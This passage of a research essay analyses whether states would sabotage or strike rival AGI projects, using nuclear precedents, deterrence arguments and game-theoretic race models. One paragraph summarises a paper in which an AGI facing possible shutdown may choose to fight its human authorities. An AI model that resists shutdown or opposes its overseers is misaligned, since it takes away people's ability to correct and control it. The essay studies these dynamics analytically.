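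Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew whether AI would favour attack or defence in cyberspace. They thought the answer would matter especially between great powers, whose resources are more evenly matched than those of most attackers and defenders. A frontier project might use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its own software, making it very hard for even a foreign state to break in. They also noted that cyberattacks had seldom done very severe, well-targeted damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces.

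In the short run, better AI probably helps saboteurs more than defenders. It can find flaws faster than a large organisation can repair them, and a project depends on suppliers and power companies with weaker defences than its own. But a test in which an AI breaks into a computer system doesn't show how long a well-funded project would stay disabled, because the owner could restore its work from backups and move it elsewhere.

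Later in the race, the advantage might shift to the leader, which would have the most capable AI in the world and could use it for defence before any rival had an equivalent. Its defences would then be strongest during an intelligence explosion, when its rivals had the most reason to attack. A rival could narrow the gap by stealing the model, but only before the new defences were in place.

A follower that expected this would have another reason to use its cyber weapons early, while they still worked. If it waited and the leader's defences held, its only options would be to let the project finish or attack it with missiles.

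## 2025 to 2026: would a state attack, and would the attack work?

Governments might attack each other's AI projects whether or not MAIM is a good strategy, and forecasts vary widely on how likely this is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme, among those who think preventive conflict is likely, and the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at the other.

### The conditions for an attack

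Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set the technical questions aside. They asked how governments would behave if progress towards AGI continued, and identified four things that would shape a decision to attack:

- what kind of shift in power the government expects
- how well each way of attacking would work
- what each would cost
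- whether the government thinks conflict is coming anyway, either as a war or as excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, as an earlier version did after working through three scenarios. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the paper's description of leaders who might still attack. They would have to believe that AGI will shift power decisively and permanently, that the shift will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force can prevent this, and that the fighting won't grow into a general war that ruins them anyway.

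If a government had a 50% chance of holding each of the four beliefs, independently of the others, the chance of it holding all four would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be 41%. The beliefs probably aren't independent, because a government that assumes the worst about a rival's intentions may also assume the worst about that rival's technology. Multiplying the probabilities could therefore make an attack look less likely than it is.

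Burdette and three RAND colleagues reached a similar conclusion about war more generally in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, July 2025).

In this analysis, the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages to arrive quickly, and whoever gets AGI first to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most technologies have, a follower can hope to catch up. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in Perry World House and RAND's collection of essays, thinks instead that governments are most likely to miscalculate during a long period before AGI, when nobody knows how far the others have got. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer.

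Kreps focuses mainly on the wait before AGI, while Burdette and Demelash focus on how fast power shifts once it arrives. A short wait followed by a slow shift in power would suit both arguments, but an intelligence explosion would probably make both periods short. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, objects in the same collection that fast races also make developers cut corners on safety and security.

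### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This reverses the usual picture, in which a follower attacks the leader.

Two advantages of the leader would help explain this. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do, while a follower that attacks an unfinished project must rely on a forecast. The leader may also be better protected against retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's dominance would do a follower 100 units of harm. The follower gives the rival's project a 30% chance of achieving dominance and its own attack a 40% chance of stopping it. The follower should then attack only if it expects less than 12 units of harm from retaliation. Having to share AGI might do a monopolist only 50 units of harm. But if the monopolist gives its rival's project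 an 80% chance of success and its own attack a 70% chance of stopping it, it would accept up to 28 units of harm from retaliation.

A monopolist also has gentler options than attacking, such as withholding chips or growing faster than its rival. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s ended without an attack.

### Reasons to expect an attack

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take that risk again, especially if a rival's AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

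A visible intelligence explosion would remove two of the reasons to doubt that a state would attack, since officials could no longer dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or regard the rival's project as harmless. But the project would be no easier to destroy, and a government that had made no preparations would have very little time to work out how to destroy it.

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, says the AI race will cause more conflict only if leaders want to use force and deterrence fails. He points out that poor prospects of success deter an attack only if it requires a large investment. Almost everything in conventional war does, but some ways of attacking an AI project would take very little. If an operation requires half a unit of investment and success would avert 100 units of harm, even a 1% chance of success justifies it.

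Burdette and Demelash could be right that war is unlikely while sabotage is common. Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals may do much to discourage large strikes, because crippling the whole American AI industry with missiles would take more than a few small strikes. But a limited or ambiguous attack below some threshold would carry little risk of a nuclear response, and neither side is likely to know in advance exactly where that threshold lies.

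States could also attack AI projects in a war that began over something else. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which either side might hit the other's AI industry to coerce or weaken its opponent. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear-armed follower has most to fear if the leader's AI would make the follower's arsenal useless. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, another of the Perry World House and RAND essays, Fearon argues that this is unlikely. The leader would need either a first strike that left the follower unable to retaliate or a nearly perfect defence.

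In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons, many of them at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Raising the reliability to 99.9% brings that to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate such odds without real tests.

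The enemy could also make the task harder, for instance with decoys. Fearon's colleague Andrew Lim suggests that if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the nuclear powers could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

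Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and the defender would have to track many of them among decoys. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon uses North Korea to show that economic size matters little once a country can retaliate. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where states bid by accepting risk. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can bid higher, so a follower would still have some bargaining power after its rival got AGI.

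In the earlier numerical example, where the cost of war is 0.1, the declining state prefers peace only if its later chance of winning stays above about 43%. With a cost that low, even a modest drop in its chance of winning could lead to war. The cost of a nuclear war would be far higher, so Fearon's conclusion holds even if AI shifts the balance somewhat.

He concedes that AI might improve the chances of a first strike until the other side adapted, and that this would be most dangerous in a crisis, when each government feared that the other would shoot first. He also concedes that an AI capable of controlling minds would defeat his countermeasures altogether, but he considers such powers fanciful. He adds that anyone who assumes AGI would have every power that physics permits should want to destroy all work on it, everywhere and immediately. Racing to get it would make little sense, because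 nobody could trust even their own government with it.

Patell and Guest cite Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani's 2025 writing on AI and nuclear deterrence in support of similar doubts. A blog post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, takes the other side. It estimates that a state could break out of mutual deterrence two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. It argues that the defender could build more weapons, find allies or keep its forces on higher alert, but that the attacker would adapt to each measure faster than the defender could introduce the next.

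Fearon's essay suggests a reply, that even a clever design still has to go through manufacturing, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. If the post is right, however, a follower would have years in which it could see the danger and still retaliate. It could use that time to protect its arsenal, and could also attack well after its rival had built AGI, when most accounts of preventive attack assume it would be too late.

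Fearon may not convince leaders even if he is right, and Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what AGI can do.

### What states did about nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons programmes. Mueller notes that nearly all the methods a state might use against an AI project, from missiles to sabotage and assassination, are familiar from efforts to stop those programmes.

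*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines cases from the Second World War to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that had no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps found this more likely if the two countries had already fought each other, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign-policy interests diverged. China and the United States fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal. The pattern may not apply to nuclear powers, but if it does, it suggests that an American attack on a Chinese project is more likely than the reverse, because only China is autocratic.

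The United States came close to such a decision in the early 1960s. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in 1963 he had his envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, about joint action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its first bomb the following month. American intelligence had recently judged that the test would probably come after the end of 1964.

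In 1969, during a border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. China by then had a small nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union did not attack. This is one of the few precedents for a great power considering a strike on the strategic programme of a nuclear-armed rival.

Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before the reactor began operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid, which many people had long regarded as a model of successful prevention, had mixed results. It forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also led Saddam Hussein to start a covert weapons programme. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War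 and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

The Stuxnet worm did its main harm at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the wider cyber campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but outside experts were sceptical because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising. The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded enrichment without the worm.

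In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and the United States then struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with bombs and missiles. The damage was much greater than Stuxnet's, but in the following weeks estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program varied widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. After the attacks, his inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

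### From centrifuges to data centres

These cases support part of Burdette and Demelash's forecast. The states that bombed nuclear sites in peacetime, or planned to, were mostly nuclear-armed states trying to keep weaker ones from getting the bomb. This is much closer to a leader defending its monopoly than to a follower attacking the leader. No rival bombed the nuclear facilities of any of today's nine nuclear powers before that power got the bomb, though several had enemies with a strong motive.

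That last fact may mean that preventive attacks are rare, or that they work well enough that the countries that suffered them, such as Iraq and Syria, never joined the nine. Either way, it is weak evidence about an attack on the United States or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Soviet restraint in 1969 is more relevant, but it is one case, and China's early arsenal threatened the Soviet Union much less than a decisive strategic advantage would.

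A centrifuge plant is also a better target than a data centre. It has a narrow purpose, and inspectors could measure its output in kilograms until they lost access. A large data centre may train a dangerous model one month and serve ordinary customers the next. Its owner can also restore lost work from backups, but nobody can restore centrifuges or enriched uranium that way. In both cases, the technical knowledge remains if the people who have it survive.

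On the other hand, a short delay might matter more in an AI race. A delay of eighteen months made little difference to a nuclear programme that had already lasted decades, but it could erase an AI leader's whole advantage.

The Iraqi case suggests how such a delay might backfire. After an attack on an American laboratory, the government, which had left AI mainly to companies, might take over the work, fund much more of it and keep it secret. The Iranian case shows that an attacker may also know less about a programme after a strike than before. If the attacked country moved its training to secret sites, its rival would have poorer intelligence when deciding whether to attack again. Iran suffered cyberattacks, assassinations and bombing over more than fifteen years, so a state that attacks a rival's AI programme should probably expect to do so more than once.

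### What officials seem to believe

Little evidence shows how governments see the danger. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND had told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", giving the first country to build it a large advantage. Fearon, in an essay from a collection that Mitre co-edited, considers this too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or preventive attacks. Senators have therefore heard the premise that makes an attack look reasonable, but we don't know from the hearing whether they believed it.

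An exercise suggests what such a belief might lead to. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Bypassing them could also remove a chance to catch errors in the intelligence.

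Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become could make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant seems hard to defend. Leaders who learn about the danger early can at least still try inspections or an agreement.

Chinese leaders may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if they expected to copy it and put it to better use. In that case, they would have reason to spy but not to sabotage. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI belonging to a private company. The Chinese military researchers who treated DeepMind as an arm of American power evidently had no such doubt, but they would not be the ones ordering an attack.

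Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced a policy of attacking the other's AI projects. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because a state preparing covert sabotage would want to keep it secret.

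## 2025 to 2026: race models in which a rival can be attacked

Most of the argument about sabotage has been in prose. Several researchers have published mathematical models of a race between states since 2025, but most of these models treat war as one of the harms of racing or leave it out.

### War as a cost that both sides share

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI. The first country to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, below 50%, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

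Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of arriving first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 16 (20% of the difference between A and B). If c is below 16, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 16, neither country has a reason to change course when both are careful or when both are reckless.

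The cost c covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers. In this model, neither country chooses to start a war, and a war would impose the same cost on both. The cost also arises only when AGI arrives, and a preventive attack would have to happen before then.

In a second version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then the countries earn ordinary income from AI each round. Let c be 10, so that accelerating alone is worth 6 more than staying careful if AGI arrives. If each country sticks to one path and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both will stay careful only if being careful earns them at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, it must earn them at least 6 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when a rival has the most reason to attack.

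### Preemption as deploying first

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, to preempt a rival is to deploy AGI first, and nobody strikes anybody.

Two states are working on an AGI whose value, V, changes unpredictably over time. The first to deploy it pays a cost I and ends the game. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises as the states spend more time on safety research. If it isn't safe, the disaster costs each state D. The follower receives a share S of the benefits of a safe AGI, so the expected payoffs are:

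- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following, and the state prefers to lead if V is above

I/((1 − 2S)π).

This threshold does not contain D. A state that stands aside doesn't escape the disaster, because its rival's AGI would be just as dangerous as its own.

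A state with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would deploy only if V were above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). This second threshold rises with D. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, each state deploys to avoid coming second, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

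For example, if I is 1, D is 100, π is 90% and S is 0, the suicide region runs from about 1.1 to 12.2. If V is 5, the leader's expected payoff is −6.5 and the follower's is −10. Leading is better by 3.5. If D rises to 1,000, the expected payoffs fall to −96.5 and −100, so the difference is unchanged, but the upper end of the suicide region rises to about 112.

A high cost makes restraint stable in Abraham and colleagues' model, but their cost term c also cancels out once a country expects the other to accelerate. The two papers disagree about whether both states could hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that voluntary pauses will fail. This is right if each state thinks the other will deploy as soon as doing so is to its advantage, because each then wants to move slightly sooner. But if V stayed at 5 and each state trusted the other to wait, both would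 get 0 instead of −6.5.

The paper recommends changing the payoffs instead. In the example, the two states together would do best to wait until V reached about 23. They would wait that long if the follower were sure of about 48% of the benefits, or if a state that deployed an unsafe AGI lost a deposit of 200, twice the cost of global ruin (D). The paper acknowledges that nobody could post such a deposit. Sharing the benefits looks more practical and would also weaken a follower's motive to attack, but the follower would have to believe that the winner would keep its promise to share.

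The pressure to deploy is even stronger if a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. It would then prefer to deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing, because it would lose 1 by deploying but reduce its expected loss from disaster by 10.

### The nuclear comparison

The prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike, discussed in the comparison of MAIM with MAD, is V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The same formula gives the top of the suicide region when the follower gets nothing. If a strike is 90% likely to succeed (π = 0.9) and the damage from retaliation (D) rises from 100 to 1,000, the prize needed rises from about 12 to about 112. But a state will deploy AGI for a prize of 1.1, however large the disaster.

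The two cases differ only in what happens to a state that waits. If neither it nor its enemy launches a nuclear strike, it keeps the peace and gets a payoff of 0. If it doesn't deploy AGI, its rival deploys instead and exposes the state to the same disaster.

An option to attack would make D matter again. In the example with V at 5 and D at 100, suppose a state could permanently disable its rival's project and then leave its own unfinished. It would prefer this to deploying first if the attack cost it less than 6.5. With D at 1,000, it would accept a cost of up to 96.5. Fear of disaster does not slow deployment in the original model, but it could make a state much more willing to use force.

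Inspections have a similar double effect. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a leader that could confirm its rival was far behind would take its time over safety. But a laggard that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe AGI "in self-defense". A laggard that could attack would have another way to respond.

### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

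In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use "preemption" in another sense, for a situation where both states race because neither dares to let the other win. Each state in their model either pauses or races, and winning by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1.

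If two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing and luck plays only a small part, the formulas imply that both states race when the loss from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 and both pause when it would be more than about 8.9. Between those values, the states face a trust dilemma.

Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the loss from a catastrophe is 2. The leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion", although the laggard only races. Their list of ways to extend the model also leaves out attack, which would matter a lot here because a careful leader would have a strong reason to stop a reckless laggard by force.

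### Games that include an attack

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, June 2026) models a race in which states can attack each other. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. Conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation can appear once the model includes the growing danger of misuse, proliferation and misaligned AI.

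Sabotage doesn't deter anyone in Root's opening game because the game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses without seeing what the other has done, so neither can offer to leave the other alone in return for restraint, and sabotage becomes just another way to compete. The game therefore doesn't test MAIM, which needs a different order of moves, in which a state first sees whether its rival is racing and then decides whether to attack.

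Root's finding about repeated play is more surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier by letting players punish cheating in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues note that this might not hold in an AI race, because AGI arrives only once and whoever gets it may have no further rounds to worry about.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also includes a strike, but between people and an AGI. Human authorities can trust the AGI or try to shut it down, and the AGI can cooperate or fight. If the AGI would gain by fighting even when people trusted it, the only equilibrium is conflict. In the paper, an AGI that expects a shutdown has more to gain from fighting. Something similar could happen between two states, since a state that leads the race and expects an attack whatever it does has less reason to hold back.

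Outside AI, economists have modelled a rising state that accepts a loss to avoid attack. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, study a trade dispute in which the rising state can keep or remove barriers to trade. Removing them makes the market more valuable but also gives the declining state more to fight over before its position gets worse.

In a numerical example, the full market is worth 10 over all periods, of which 1 comes from the first. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a trade war now and 20% later, and a war costs each side 1. If the rising state removes its barriers at once, war is worth 4 to the declining state and peace is worth at most 1.9, so it attacks. If the barriers instead cut the market to 40% of its value and would stay in place for good after a war, war is worth only 1 to the declining state and peace can be worth up to 1.3. The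 rising state can then keep its barriers for one period to avoid war, remove them safely afterwards and end up with 8.4, instead of the 4 it would get by removing them at once.

A leader in AI might likewise gain by slowing down for a while. The parallel isn't exact, because a state that attacks an AI project may care more about avoiding domination than about winning a market. A smaller prize would help only if it also meant a smaller loss for the rival.

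### A simple race with an attack

This example is the author's own. A leading state can race or hold back. Holding back is worth 10 to it, and racing gives it a 30% chance of a prize worth 100. Its rival loses 100 if the leader wins. If the leader races, the rival detects it with probability o and can then attack. An attack stops the project with probability s. Whether or not it works, the leader loses 20 and the rival loses 5.

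If the rival couldn't attack, as in a purely commercial race, racing would be worth 30 to the leader, and the leader would race. When attacks are possible, attacking reduces the rival's expected loss by 30s (a 30% chance of losing 100, multiplied by s), so the rival attacks if s is above one in six. Racing is then worth 30 − o(30s + 20) to the leader.

| Chance that the rival sees the race (o) | Chance that an attack works (s) | What the rival gains by attacking, before its cost of 5 | Value of racing to the leader | What the leader does |
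|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 15 | 2 | Holds back |
| 30% | 50% | 15 | 19.5 | Races |
| 80% | 10% | 3 | 30 | Races |

In the top row, the threat of attack deters the leader from racing, so the rival never has to attack. In the middle row, the leader races despite the threat because the rival probably won't notice. In the bottom row, the rival notices the race but doesn't attack, because attacking would leave it worse off.

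*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the top row's conditions as states being able to see each other's progress and sabotage each other's projects. Mazarr doubts that either superpower could do enough damage without nuclear weapons, which amounts to expecting a low s.

Being further ahead can now make a state worse off. With o still at 80% and s at 50%, a leader with a 9% chance of winning isn't worth attacking, so racing is worth 9 to it. At 30%, the leader is worth attacking, and racing is worth only 2. The leader needs a chance of more than about 43% before racing becomes better than holding back, so the threat mostly restrains leaders that are far enough ahead to frighten a rival but not far enough ahead to accept the damage.

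Secrecy and hardening also become moves in the race. Hiding the project well enough to cut o from 80% to 30% makes racing worth 9.5 more than holding back, so the leader would give up as much as 9.5 to hide it. Hardening that cuts s from 50% to 20% achieves nothing, because the rival still attacks and racing is still worth slightly less than 10. Once s falls below one in six, the attacks stop and racing is worth 30. Hardening is therefore worth up to 20 to the leader, but only if it expects to get s below that threshold.

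Here, a leader holds back if it expects its rival to see the race. Information has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams that knew more about each other often cut more corners.

### Attacking on suspicion

So far the rival attacks only when it sees a race. But if it knows all the numbers, it can work out what a hidden leader will do. When o is 30%, the leader does better by racing, so the rival should attack even if it sees nothing.

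If an attack on a leader that is holding back also does 20 units of damage, a leader that expects an attack in any case gets −5 from racing and −10 from holding back. The leader therefore races, the rival attacks, and both are worse off than if the leader had held back and the rival had not attacked. Secrecy, which seemed worthwhile in the earlier case, here lowers the leader's payoff by 15.

When o is 80%, peace is possible but not certain. If the leader expects the rival to attack only if it sees the leader racing, the leader holds back, and a rival that expects this has no reason to attack. If the leader expects an attack anyway, it races, which gives the rival good reason to attack. The two states are again in a trust dilemma, with war as the bad outcome. A leader in this position might want to make itself easier to watch or find another way to prove its restraint, a problem that Patell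 and Guest take up.

### What depends on the numbers

Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result in the top row of the table. Each line below changes only one number, and the rival again attacks only what it sees.

| Number | Value in the example | When the leader races after all |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for the leader | 100 | Above about 144 |
| Value of holding back | 10 | Below 2 |
| Damage that an attack does to the leader | 20 | Below 10 |
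| Cost of attacking to the rival | 5 | Above 15, because the rival no longer attacks |
| Rival's loss if the leader wins | 100 | Below about 33, for the same reason |

The attacker's loss of 15 from attacking is probably the most doubtful number. It might be about right for covert sabotage, but an attacker could lose far more than 15 by launching a missile strike on a nuclear power. The example therefore applies poorly to kinetic strikes unless the rival also expects to lose far more than 100.

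The damage to the leader matters because racing would still be worth 18 if sabotage stopped the project and did no other harm, so the leader would carry on. Rehman and colleagues raised this objection to MAIM.

The rival's loss in the model is the loss it believes it would suffer. If policymakers dismiss superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues expect, the believed loss is low and the leader is free to race. An evident intelligence explosion would raise both the believed loss and the chance that the rival detects the race, perhaps suddenly. A leader that was safe when it started racing could then become a target.

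If the rival will attack what it sees, a higher chance of being seen makes racing less attractive to the leader, whatever the other numbers are. But whether this is enough to stop the leader from racing depends on those numbers.

The example also assumes that a successful attack ends the project for good, when sabotage might only delay it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead. A follower that is six months behind but advances only half as fast as the leader did needs twelve months to catch up, so sabotage that stopped the leader for eight months would leave the leader in front. If the follower can copy enough of the leader's work to advance twice as fast as the leader did, stopping the leader for three months would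 be enough for the follower to catch up.

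## 2026: proposals to reassure rivals so that they do not attack

A country that fears an attack on its AI project can fortify its data centres, threaten to retaliate, or try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince China or another rival that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage. They worry most about "trampling", which means using the advantage to undermine another country's survival.

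Under the strategy they call restraint, the United States would decide not to threaten any country's survival, even if its AI made this easy. It could go on building powerful AI, which Katzke and Futerman oppose, and, unlike under MAIM, it would not have to leave its data centres open to sabotage. But its rivals would have to trust the United States to keep its promise even when they could no longer punish it for breaking its word.

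### Two reasons to doubt a promise

Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power shift problem, a version of Powell's commitment problem. Other countries can hurt the United States today, so its present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if they couldn't. Penalties might also stop deterring it, because a sum that looks enormous now could become trivial if AI made the American economy many times larger.

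The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change. An election may bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held this much power, so even a long record of moderation is a poor guide to how leaders would use it.

### Making a promise costly to break

States can support a promise with costly signals. Political scientists classify these signals by when the state takes the loss and whether the loss depends on what it does later. Patell and Guest add foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible.

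| Approach | What the state gives up | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Something later, but only if it breaks its promise | A president publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty when using powerful AI |
| Sunk cost | Something now, whatever it does later | The government pays for research on making AI models follow published rules |
| Installment cost | Something later, whatever it does | The government keeps paying for that research every year |
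| Reducible cost | Something now, which it recovers by keeping its promise | The government places AI chips under foreign control |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The ability to trample | Developers build only AI systems that refuse to help with trampling |

An appendix to the paper contains a model of when tying hands can prevent a war. A leader will gain a decisive advantage unless its rival attacks first. The leader may be restrained or aggressive, and the rival doesn't know which. An aggressive leader gains V_D if it tramples the rival, while a restrained one gains nothing from doing so. The leader first makes a promise, and will lose m if it breaks it. The rival then decides whether to attack. In a war, each side loses c. If the rival is trampled, it loses V_B, which is more than c. If there is neither war nor trampling, both get 0.

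Suppose, with invented numbers, that V_D is 50, c is 20 and V_B is 100. The solution starts from the last decision:

1. Once an aggressive leader has its advantage, it gets 50 − m by trampling and 0 by keeping its promise. It therefore keeps the promise if m is at least 50.
2. If m is 60, the rival knows that even an aggressive leader will keep its promise, so it has no reason to start a war that would cost it 20.
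3. Both kinds of leader therefore make the promise, since the rival would attack a leader that refused.

The promise works here even though the rival cannot tell which kind of leader made it. If m is only 30, an aggressive leader makes the same promise, waits, and then tramples its rival for a net gain of 20.

Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could make m large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with a country, but a dominant country might not need those dealings.

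Sunk costs reassure a rival even less. The leader has spent the money whether or not it tramples anyone, so the cost doesn't affect that decision. Nor does paying it show that the leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would match any payment a restrained one would make. In the example, a restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would also gain 50 by trampling. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs can work, because a leader that tramples loses its deposit, but in the example the deposit would have to be at least 50, the gain from trampling.

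A further appendix adds the chance, p, that a restrained leader later turns aggressive. The rival holds back only if p is no more than c/V_B, which is 20% in the example. If the leader had a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance would pass 20% in the fifth year. The formula assumes that a leader that turns aggressive will break its promise, but with a gain of 50 and a penalty of 60, it would do better to keep it. Turning aggressive would matter if the new leaders valued dominance at more than the penalty, say at 80.

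### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest think no single measure available today would reassure rivals enough, but that several together might. Diplomacy is the easiest. Private assurances prove little because an insincere government could give them just as easily, but regular talks would let the United States find out whether its rivals believed it, and give them some evidence that its aims had not changed.

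Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. This would be a signal rather than a guarantee, since users often get AI systems to do things their developers forbid. Chips that limit what an AI can do might offer more assurance, but they could take several years to develop.

The government could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over the use of force. The Pentagon can limit information about its most secret weapons programmes to a few people on each relevant congressional committee. Patell and Guest suggest removing this power for weapons derived from AI.

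New laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike with AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Congress would also have to deal with covert action, which a president can currently hide from most of its members indefinitely.

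Some of these measures could cause the alarm they are supposed to reduce. If the Pentagon suddenly published rules for AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that the Pentagon expected to have them soon. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because such rules would be only weak evidence of an approaching decisive advantage.

### More speculative commitments

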